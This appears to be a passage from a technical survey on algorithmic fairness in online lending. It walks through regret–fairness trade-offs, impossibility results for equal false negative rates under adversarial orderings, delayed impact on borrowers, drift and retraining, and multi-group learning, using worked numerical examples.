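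They also tested learning algorithms that rely on this number. In their simulation, applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10. A score rises by one when a borrower repays, falls by one after a default, and stays the same after a refusal. Three fairness methods that measured the gap only among accepted people had true gaps of 30 to 41 points, compared with 38 points for an algorithm with no fairness goal.

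One remedy is to predict the missing outcomes, but errors in those predictions distort the measured gap. Suppose 20% of the people the lender refuses in each group would repay, and the lender predicts this correctly for A but predicts only 10% for B. It then estimates that 80 of the people it refused in B would have repaid, when the true number is 160. B's true positive rate appears to be 160/240 = 67%, and the gap appears to be 13 points.

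Valdrighi and colleagues therefore designed a method that predicts the missing outcomes and rewards the lender for accepting a wider range of people, which keeps the predictions reliable. Its true gap averaged 3 points, compared with 5 for a method that could see every outcome. However, the lender using it earned about 60% less than one with no fairness goal. Both started with 1,000 units of money in the simulation, and they finished with 1,246 and about 1,625 respectively.

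### Accept everyone, then learn

Bechavod and colleagues give an algorithm with proven limits on both regret and unfairness. They assume that applicants are independent draws from one fixed population, and they measure regret against the most accurate rule with a gap of at most γ. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Accept the first T₀ applicants and record who repays.
2. Use these records to estimate the gap of every available rule, and keep the rules whose estimated gap is at most γ plus a margin for sampling error.
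3. For each later applicant, choose at random among the remaining rules, favouring those that seem to make fewer mistakes.

Accepting everyone always meets equal opportunity, so the lender gets complete data in the opening period without breaking the per-round condition. Refusing everyone would also meet the condition but would reveal no outcomes.

The available rules include random mixtures of classifiers, but the most accurate rule within the permitted gap needs a mixture of at most two. On Pinzón and colleagues' graph of error against gap, that rule lies on an edge of the polygon, and each edge connects the points for two classifiers.

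In the third step, the lender again sees outcomes only for people it accepts, so it can't count its wrongful refusals. It can instead assign a loss of 0 for accepting a repayer, 2 for accepting a defaulter and 1 for refusing anyone, which it can do without knowing what a refused applicant would have done. Compared with a plain count of mistakes, these losses are the same for repayers and exactly 1 higher for defaulters, whatever the decision. Every rule's total therefore rises by the same amount. Regret doesn't change, because it depends only on the differences between rules.

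The lender also has to compare rules that it seldom uses, which it does by giving more weight to outcomes it had only a small chance of observing. If it accepts a certain kind of applicant one time in ten, each outcome it observes for that kind counts ten times. The estimates become erratic when the chances are tiny, so the algorithm always keeps a small minimum probability of accepting and of refusing.

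Bechavod and colleagues state their theorems for false positive rates and say that analogous results hold for false negative rates. The opening period needs no change, because accepting everyone makes both rates equal across groups. The second step needs the records to include enough people from each group who repaid, rather than enough who defaulted as in the published version.

### Why some slack is unavoidable

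No finite sample can prove that a useful rule's gap is at most γ if the true gap is close to γ. A lender that had to stay within γ and was judged against the best rule with a gap of γ might never be able to stop using the constant rules. Bechavod and colleagues therefore let the lender exceed γ by a small amount.

The size of this excess depends on how long the lender accepts everyone. Estimates from n people are typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, while the regret from accepting n people indiscriminately is proportional to n. If n is T^(2α), with α between 1/4 and 1/2, the regret is of order T^(2α) and the excess unfairness is of order T^(−α). Reducing α below 1/4 wouldn't lower the order of the regret, because the later learning already adds about √T.

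For a million applicants, ignoring constants, the trade-off looks like this:

| α | Regret | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

At α = 1/2 the regret is as large as the number of applicants, so the guarantee is empty.

The constants matter in practice. If the lender accepts 1,000 people, half from each group, it will see about 250 repayers from A and 160 from B. For a rule that refuses half of the repayers in each group, the standard error of the estimated gap is 5 points, so errors of 10 points would not be unusual. After 10,000 people, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. The margin must also cover all the rules under consideration at once, which makes it larger.

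The opening period also costs money. In the lending example, lending to everyone loses an average of $290 per applicant, while the best equal-opportunity rule earns about $26. Accepting the first 1,000 of a million applicants would cost about $316,000 compared with using that rule from the start, or 1.2% of what the rule could earn on the full million. Accepting the first 10,000 would cost about 12%.

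A much simpler method does equally well at α = 1/3. The lender accepts everyone for about T^(2/3) rounds, picks the rule that looks best among those that look fair, and keeps it from then on. According to Bechavod and colleagues, this gives regret of order T^(2/3) and an excess gap of order T^(−1/3), the same as in the table's middle row. The more complicated algorithm is worth using when the lender wants less regret and will accept a larger gap.

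No algorithm can improve on the trade-off in general. The proof uses two populations that are almost identical. In both, accepting everyone and refusing everyone are each wrong half the time, and two other rules are each wrong at most a quarter of the time. In each population, one of these two better rules has a gap of 4γ and the other has no gap, but the rule with the gap differs between the populations.

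A lender with a limit of γ can use the unfair rule for at most a quarter of its decisions, since a quarter of 4γ is γ. Until the lender knows which population it faces, either useful rule could be the unfair one, so the lender must use the constant rules for about half its decisions. Telling the populations apart takes on the order of 1/γ² applicants, and until then the lender makes avoidable mistakes at a steady rate. With γ = T^(−α), the regret is of order T^(2α), which matches the algorithm's regret.

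This lower bound concerns only the rate of growth. For a million applicants and α = 1/4, the constants in the proof guarantee far less than one extra mistake. A particular lender might do much better than the table suggests if its useful rules are easier to tell apart than those in the proof.

### When decisions change the applicants

The algorithm assumes a fixed population, but loans affect the people who get them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model one round of this effect. If a repaid loan raises a person's credit rating by g points and a default lowers it by h, a borrower with a chance s of repaying can expect a change of

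s × g − (1 − s) × h.

Refused applicants keep their ratings, so the change in a group's average rating is the sum of these expected changes over its members who get loans, divided by the size of the group.

Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100. In the lending example, a borrower who scores 0.8 gains 20 points on average, and one who scores 0.2 loses 70. The table compares the original rule with the two ways of equalising false negative rates and a rule that accepts half of each group to meet demographic parity.

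| Policy | Change in A's average rating | Change in B's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | +10 | +4 |
| Equal opportunity, fewer loans in A | +6.3 | +4 |
| Equal opportunity, more loans in B | +10 | −29.6 |
| Demographic parity, more loans in B | +10 | −17 |

Neither version of equal opportunity helps group B. One slows group A's progress, and the other makes the lender give loans to hundreds of people in B who will default. Group B's average gain is highest when 20% of its members have loans, and it becomes a loss above about 26%.

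A profit-seeking bank's choice between the two versions depends on the sizes of the groups. Raising B to A's standard costs the bank $240 per member of B, and lowering A to B's standard costs $18.75 per member of A. If there were fewer than about 78 applicants from B for every 1,000 from A, lending more to B would be cheaper. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that equal opportunity can lower a disadvantaged group's average rating when the group is small enough.

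Equal opportunity can also help. With these numbers, borrowers gain on average if their chance of repaying is above 67%, and the bank breaks even at 70%. A lender with fine-grained scores could meet the criterion partly by lending to people between 67% and 70%, who benefit although the bank loses a little. More generally, Liu and colleagues assume that any loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's rating on average. An unconstrained bank then never lowers a group's average rating, but it may make fewer loans than would help the group most.

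In other cases, equal opportunity reduces lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 150 of that group's 1,000 members have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 2% chance. A lender that accepts those 150 accepts 89% of the group's repayers. In group A it accepts half of all members but only 80% of repayers. The cheapest way for the lender to equalise the two rates is to refuse about 15 of the 150. Demographic parity never reduces lending to the disadvantaged group, but in other populations it can do more harm than equal opportunity. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is no general rule for which criterion gives better outcomes.

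They find that both criteria are more likely to help a disadvantaged group if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, because the bank then lends the group too little and the criteria increase lending. They also suggest directly maximising the group's average improvement within a limit on lost profit. This requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers, which is also needed to claim with confidence that equal opportunity will help them.

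The original model covers one round and leaves out the bank's later profits. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy's later profits cover its initial losses. If an applicant has a 69% chance of repaying, the example bank loses an average of $10 on the loan. Suppose repayment raises the applicant's chance to 75%, so that the next loan earns $50 on average. If the applicant defaults on the first loan, the bank refuses them next time. Lending now therefore adds an average of about $35 in later profit, which exceeds the $10 loss.

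Valdrighi and colleagues prove that in such conditions some fairer policy leaves both the bank and the worse-off group at least as well off as a policy that ignores fairness, and leaves one of them better off. Their main result covers policies that help the worse-off group without cutting loans to the better-off group. If the lender also refuses more people in the better-off group to equalise the two, the gains in one group have to outweigh the losses in the other.

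They also describe how a false negative rate can fall because refusals make people less creditworthy. Suppose refusal leaves people unable to pay for training or repairs, and 60 of the 160 repayers whom the lender refuses in group B become people who would default. When everyone applies again, B has 260 repayers and the lender refuses 100 of them, so B's false negative rate drops from 50% to 38%. The cumulative condition doesn't solve this problem, since it too counts only those who would repay at the time they apply.

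### Drift and retraining

Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that if only the base rates change, a fixed classifier keeps the same false negative and false positive rates in each group. Those rates depend on how features are distributed among repayers and among defaulters, not on how many there are of each. So a classifier that meets equal opportunity before such a change still meets it afterwards, although it may stop meeting demographic parity or predictive parity.

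Suppose a recession cuts group B's repayment rate from 32% to 20% in this way. Under its original rule, the lender still refuses half of B's repayers, but only 68% of the people it accepts in B now repay, down from 80%. If the lender then recalibrates its scores, the scores of B's high scorers drop from 0.8 to 0.68. With a cut-off of 0.7, it would refuse all of them, and B's false negative rate would rise from 50% to 100%. The update would widen the gap in false negative rates between the groups from 30 points, where the recession alone left it, to 80.

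Real drift often changes more than the base rates. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations on US military veterans. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, hospital readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tracked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They kept one set of models fixed and recalibrated the other whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the outcomes of patients as a whole.

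A false negative here is a patient whose complication the model fails to flag. In 2013, the models' false negative rates were already higher for women than for men, by 14 percentage points for readmission and 18 for pneumonia.

The clearest changes over time were in false positives. The gap between men's and women's false positive rates widened in all three fixed models. Updating returned the gap to about its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also gave a growing share of false alarms, especially for black patients. Updating improved its performance for both black and white patients but did not close the gap between them.

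Updating also raised the readmission model's false negative rate. The fixed version caught a larger share of readmissions over the years, but the updated version caught a smaller share than it had at the start, even though its accuracy and calibration improved. An update can therefore improve a model on the measures that prompted it while causing it to miss more of the people equal opportunity is meant to protect.

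These results are exploratory. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, and their main findings on widening gaps concern false positives and overall accuracy. But the results show that something besides the base rates had changed, because a change in base rates alone would have left the fixed models' false positive rates unchanged.

Gaps in false negative rates can also change over time in credit scoring. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the opportunity difference by race ranged from about 1 to 8 points across test years and varied most during a simulated recession.

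The hospital researchers could measure such changes because they knew what happened to every patient, flagged or not. A lender that wants to track its false negative rates has to keep accepting a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise refuse. In the lending example, those loans would lose an average of $500 each.

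## Why low regret and equal false negative rates conflict when data arrive in any order

Bechavod and colleagues' algorithm keeps regret and unfairness small only while applicants keep coming from the same population. Blum and colleagues instead let applicants arrive in any order. To isolate the effect of the order, they assume that every rule the lender can choose from already has equal false negative rates. They prove that even then, no algorithm can always combine these rules so that the lender makes about as few mistakes as the best rule and keeps the false negative rates equal.

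### Fair rules and fair combinations

Blum and colleagues call a rule fair in isolation if its false negative rate is the same in every group on every sequence of applicants. Refusing everyone and accepting everyone both qualify. A lender that mixes such rules is fair in composition if it meets the cumulative condition described earlier, within a tolerance α.

If applicants came from one fixed population, the lender would soon find the most accurate rule and could then keep using it. Each rule is fair in isolation, so the lender's decisions would also be fair, apart from a short learning period. Any conflict must therefore come from the order in which people apply.

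The proofs use a slightly weaker condition than ordinary low regret. The lender's mistakes may exceed 1 + ε times those of the best rule, for a small fixed ε, only by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of applicants. Any lender with low regret meets this condition, so proving it impossible also rules out low regret.

### A lender that ignores group membership

Suppose 8,000 people apply, half from each group, and the lender has two rules. One refuses everyone, and the other gets 26% of its decisions wrong at random, regardless of the applicant's group or outcome. Used alone, each rule has the same false negative rate for both groups. Half of each group would repay, but all of group B's defaulters apply before any of its repayers.

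| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from A | 1,000 repayers, 1,000 defaulters | 1,000 repayers, 1,000 defaulters |
| Applicants from B | 2,000 defaulters | 2,000 repayers |
| Mistakes if the lender refuses everyone | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Mistakes if it follows the noisy rule | 1,040 | 1,040 |

The proof that a low-regret lender treats A's repayers worse has three steps.

1. In the first half, the lender must refuse almost everyone. It doesn't know what comes next, and everyone in the second half might default. Refusing everyone would then cause no further mistakes, so a lender that had followed the noisy rule could never make up its 40 extra mistakes. That number grows in proportion to the number of applicants, which low regret forbids.
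2. In the second half, the lender must switch to the noisy rule almost at once. Refusing everyone is now wrong 75% of the time. The noisy rule will finish with 2,080 mistakes, and the lender has already made 1,000. It can refuse only about 80 more people regardless of what the noisy rule recommends before it falls behind.
3. All of B's repayers apply in the second half, and the lender refuses 26% of them. Half of A's repayers apply in the first half, when the lender refuses practically all of them, and it refuses 26% of the rest. A's false negative rate is therefore 63%.

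The gap in false negative rates is 37 percentage points. As the noisy rule's error rate approaches 25% from above, A's false negative rate approaches 5/8 and B's approaches 1/4, so the gap approaches the 3/8 in Blum and colleagues' first theorem.

The lender always treats the two groups identically, so repayers from A and B who apply on the same day have the same chance of a loan. This sequence therefore violates only the cumulative condition. A's early repayers could still object that refusing everyone is the more accurate policy in the first half only because of B's defaulters. Among A's applicants, refusing everyone is wrong 50% of the time, while the noisy rule is wrong only 26%.

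In hindsight, the lender could have followed the noisy rule from the start. It would have refused 26% of the repayers in both groups and had no regret, since the noisy rule turned out to be the best fixed rule. The only obstacle is that the second half of the applicants could have been different. With 8,000 applicants this hardly matters, because a typical regret bound of √T already allows about 90 extra mistakes. With 800,000, following the noisy rule in the first half would risk 4,000 extra mistakes, while the bound allows only about 900.

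### Using group membership does not remove the conflict

A lender that could use group membership could easily handle this sequence by refusing everyone from B in the first half, following the noisy rule for A, and switching to the noisy rule for B when B's repayers began to apply. Blum and colleagues point out that the law often prevents using group membership, for example in hiring. Their second theorem shows that even with group membership, a lender can fail on other sequences.

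This time, one rule refuses everyone and the other accepts everyone. Group A makes up a minority share b of the applicants. An imagined opponent knows how likely the lender is to accept each applicant and then decides whether that applicant would repay.

The opponent's first phase covers about 1% of the applicants. In this phase, everyone from B defaults. Someone from A would repay if the lender's probability of refusing them is at least about 99%, and would default otherwise.

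The lender could avoid this trap by always giving people from A more than a 1% chance of a loan. But the opponent could then make everyone default from that point on, and the lender would keep lending to some of them. Refusing everyone would have caused fewer mistakes, by a margin that grows in proportion to the number of applicants. A low-regret lender must therefore sometimes be almost certain to refuse, and the people it refuses at those times are the ones who would have repaid.

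In the remaining 99% of applications, everyone from A defaults and everyone from B would repay. All of A's repayers therefore applied during the first phase, and A's false negative rate is about 99%. Accepting everyone is now wrong only about A, so the lender has to accept many of B's repayers to keep up. The proof shows that it can refuse at most a share 0.5 / (1 − b) of them, which gives a gap of at least

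0.99 − 0.5 / (1 − b) = (0.49 − 0.99b) / (1 − b).

The theorem requires b to be below 0.49. The gap is at least 43 points if A supplies a tenth of the applicants, 32 if it supplies a quarter, and 1 if it supplies 49%. These figures are conservative because the proof uses 49% as the accept-everyone rule's error rate in the long phase, however small A is. Using A's actual share instead raises the minimum gap at b = 0.25 to 64 points.

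The argument fails when the groups are the same size. The lender could then refuse everyone in both phases and make no more mistakes than if it had accepted everyone. Its false negative rate would be 100% in both groups, an extreme form of levelling down. Blum and colleagues leave open which combinations of group size and base rate allow a lender to have both low regret and equal rates.

The second theorem is also less practical than the first. With a million applications and b = 0.25, the proof guarantees only about 25 repayers from A, while √T regret allows about 1,000 mistakes. Few applicants can base their repayment on a lender's exact probability of refusing them. The first theorem needs only one change in who applies, which a recession or a new advertising campaign could cause.

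### Equal error rates and multiplicative weights

Blum and colleagues then replace equal false negative rates with equalized error rates, which requires the share of wrong decisions of either kind to be the same in every group. If every available rule meets this condition on every sequence, a lender can preserve it by running a standard algorithm, multiplicative weights, separately for each group. The algorithm works as follows:

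1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. For each applicant, choose a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. After learning the outcome, multiply the weight of every rule that was wrong by 1 − η, where η is a small number such as 0.1.

If one rule has made 10 mistakes and another has made 2, their weights at η = 0.1 are 0.35 and 0.81, so the lender follows the better rule 70% of the time. Once the rules have made 50 and 10 mistakes, the lender follows the better one more than 98% of the time.

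To see why this preserves equality, let L be the lender's expected number of mistakes, L* the number made by the best rule, and d the number of rules. Each applicant reduces the total weight by a fraction of about η times the lender's chance of a mistake, so the total ends near d × e^(−ηL). The best rule's weight ends near e^(−ηL*). The total can't be less than the best rule's weight or more than d times that weight, so approximately

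L* ≤ L ≤ L* + (log d) / η.

The right-hand inequality is the usual low-regret guarantee, and the left-hand one shows that the lender also does no better than the best rule. The lender's error rate in each group therefore ends close to that of the group's best rule. Every rule has the same error rate in both groups, so the lender's error rates nearly match too. With two rules, η = 0.01 and a tolerance of 6 points, the proof requires about 7,000 applicants from each group. If the rules' own error rates differ between groups by up to κ, the guaranteed gap grows by at most κ.

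Two groups can have equal error rates but unequal false negative rates, which violates equal opportunity. If the lender runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each group on the 8,000 applicants from the first example, each copy makes mistakes about 26% of the time. But B's copy learns to refuse everyone in the first half, when the noisy rule makes 520 mistakes. It then keeps refusing people until refusing everyone would have made as many total mistakes as the noisy rule, after about 700 repayers. B's false negative rate ends at about 52% and A's at 26%, so the gap has reversed.

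The original lending example has the same problem, since the lender is equally accurate in both groups. Blum and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If half the applicants in each of two equally large ethnic groups merit a college place, a racist admissions officer could admit everyone from one group and nobody from the other, and both groups would have the same error rate. They recommend requiring equal error rates where every mistake does similar harm, such as in speech recognition.

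### Why a shared copy fails, and why a faster learner can too

Running one copy of the algorithm for everybody can produce very unequal error rates. Suppose the groups take turns to apply, and in each quarter of the year one of two rules is always right and the other always wrong. Each rule then misjudges half of each group. The table gives the approximate number of mistakes for η = 0.1.

| Quarter | Applicants | Rule that is right | Mistakes with one shared copy | Mistakes with separate copies |
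|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 from A | Rule 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 1,000 from B | Rule 2 | 994 | 7 |
| 3 | 1,000 from A | Rule 2 | 7 | 994 |
| 4 | 1,000 from B | Rule 1 | 994 | 994 |

The shared copy learns from A's applicants that rule 1 is better, then applies rule 1 to B's applicants just as it stops being the better rule. By the time rule 2 has caught up, A's applicants are back. The shared copy's error rate is below 1% for A and above 99% for B. With separate copies, it is about 50% in each group. The total number of mistakes is the same either way, so separation here only changes how they are divided between the groups. Blum and colleagues prove that the same failure affects any low-regret algorithm whose choices depend only on the difference between the rules' total mistakes.

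Separate copies are not enough if the algorithm performs nearly as well as the best sequence of rules with a few switches, rather than just the best single rule. Suppose everyone from A applies first, and whichever rule the lender favours at each moment turns out to be wrong. The lender then makes mistakes on at least half of A. B's applicants arrive next, in two blocks. Rule 1 is wrong throughout the first block and rule 2 throughout the second, and each rule makes as many mistakes on B as it did on A. An algorithm that tracks changes soon follows rule 2 and later switches to rule 1, so it makes very few mistakes on B. The gap in error rates between A and B can approach 50 percentage points.

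Multiplicative weights avoids this gap because it switches too slowly to benefit from the pattern in B. A lender that adopted it to avoid the gap would make worse decisions about B than it could, without improving any decision about A.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Assuming that each rule is fair in isolation strengthens the impossibility results, since the conflict arises even when every rule is perfectly fair, but it weakens the positive result, because few useful rules have equal error rates on every possible sequence. Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021), in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, consider the assumption heavy and of limited interest. They add that Blum and colleagues do not establish when such rules exist for general measures of loss.

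Without the assumption, low regret can conflict with equal error rates even in a fixed population. Suppose everyone in the north of a city would default, as would 55% of people in the south. Refusing everyone is the most accurate policy in both places. If 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in the north, that policy wrongly refuses 4.5% of A and 40.5% of B. A low-regret lender that can't see group membership still has to follow it. Chzhen and colleagues, whose example this one is based on, find that the gap in error rates can be kept within 5 points only if the groups' features have nearly the same distribution. The share of people living in any given set of places could differ between the groups by at most 11 points.

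Chzhen and colleagues' general method treats regret and fairness as running averages that the lender tries to steer into a target region. When features and groups come from a fixed distribution, the lender can always reach the region if it has a suitable response to every way outcomes might depend on features and groups. If it can't reach the region, the method can find the best achievable compromise. They calculate this compromise for calibration and demographic parity, but not for equal false negative rates.

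Blum and colleagues also assume that the lender learns every applicant's outcome, including the outcomes of those it refuses. This again strengthens the impossibility results, because a real lender knows less. But it seriously limits the positive result, because multiplicative weights uses those outcomes to update every rule's weight.

Similar conflicts arise outside fairness too. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025) cites a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues, who showed that when conditions can change arbitrarily, a learner can't always compete with the best fixed action that meets a constraint on average. Researchers usually respond by weakening one of the goals. For instance, *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) guarantees only ρ / (1 + ρ) of the best possible reward, where ρ measures how much room the constraints leave. If ρ is 0.25, that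 fraction is one fifth.

Another option is to change how the learner measures fairness. *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* (2024) evaluates each round's model on that round's data and tries to keep the sum of the fairness violations small. This measure is closer to the per-round condition, which the lender in the first example satisfied. The paper also criticises ordinary regret because the best fixed model may be poor in a changing environment.

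### Low regret within every group

Two of the same researchers later argued that people often want accurate decisions more than equal ones (Blum and Lykouris, 2019, *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*). A hospital, for example, should not treat the majority worse because it lacks data about a minority. They therefore ask the lender to have low regret within each group, compared with the best rule for that group, which may differ between groups. This goal is now called online multi-group learning. If the groups don't overlap and the lender can see who belongs to which, it can run one low-regret algorithm per group. This no longer works when groups overlap, as Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024) point out in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*. A 70-year-old woman belongs to both the group of women and the group of older people, and the two groups' algorithms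 might produce different decisions about her.

Blum and Lykouris solve this with "sleeping experts". They make a copy of every rule for each group, and each copy makes predictions only for applicants in that group. Existing algorithms can combine the copies' predictions so that the lender does almost as well as each copy on the applicants that copy covers. The regret in a group with n applicants is of order √(n × log N), where N is the total number of copies. With ten rules, five groups and ten further copies covering everyone, N is 60. Ignoring constants, the regret for a group of 10,000 is about 200 mistakes, or 2%.

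The method can be extended to lenders that see outcomes only for people they accept. One version divides the applicants into blocks and accepts one randomly chosen person from each block to learn the outcome. With a million applicants, each block contains 100 people. The regret in a group of 10,000 then rises to about 2,000 mistakes, or 20% of the group, so the guarantee is weak for small groups.

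The approach depends on counting every mistake equally. Blum and Lykouris show that it can fail if the goal is instead a low average of the false negative and false positive rates for each group. Suppose groups C and D have 1,000 members each, including 200 people who belong to both. Everyone only in C would repay, everyone only in D would default, and half of the 200 shared members would repay, with no way to tell which half.

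C's best rule accepts its 800 exclusive members and refuses the shared ones. It wrongly refuses 100 of C's 900 repayers and accepts none of its 100 defaulters, for an average error rate of 5.6%. D's best rule refuses its exclusive members and accepts the shared ones, also averaging 5.6%. The lender can't follow both rules for the shared members. If it accepts half of them at random, the average is 27.8% in each group, and any other share makes one group worse off. The rules conflict because a shared defaulter is one of 100 defaulters in C but one of 900 in D, so accepting one raises C's average error rate nine times as much as D's.

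Later work deals mainly with large numbers of groups and rules. Blum and Lykouris' method keeps a weight for every pair of a group and a rule, which becomes impractical if the groups include every combination of many attributes. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (2023) removes the need to list all the rules, and Deng and colleagues remove the need to list the groups as well. Their algorithms search for a group and a rule that does much better on that group than the current predictions. No efficient algorithm of this kind can guarantee low regret against an unrestricted opponent, so they limit the order, for example by assuming that applicants come from distributions that are not too concentrated, or that the lender knows in advance which applicants could appear.

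*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that, for a fixed population, an efficient search needs essentially no more data than one with unlimited computation. The search has to consider groups and rules together, because separate search procedures for each can't in general be combined efficiently unless P = NP. Under the general guarantee, achieving a given accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population still takes about 100 times as much data as achieving it only for the population as a whole.

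None of these methods is designed to equalise false negative rates. The lender's original rule is already the most accurate its scores allow in both A and B, so its regret within each group is zero, but the two groups' false negative rates still differ by 30 points.
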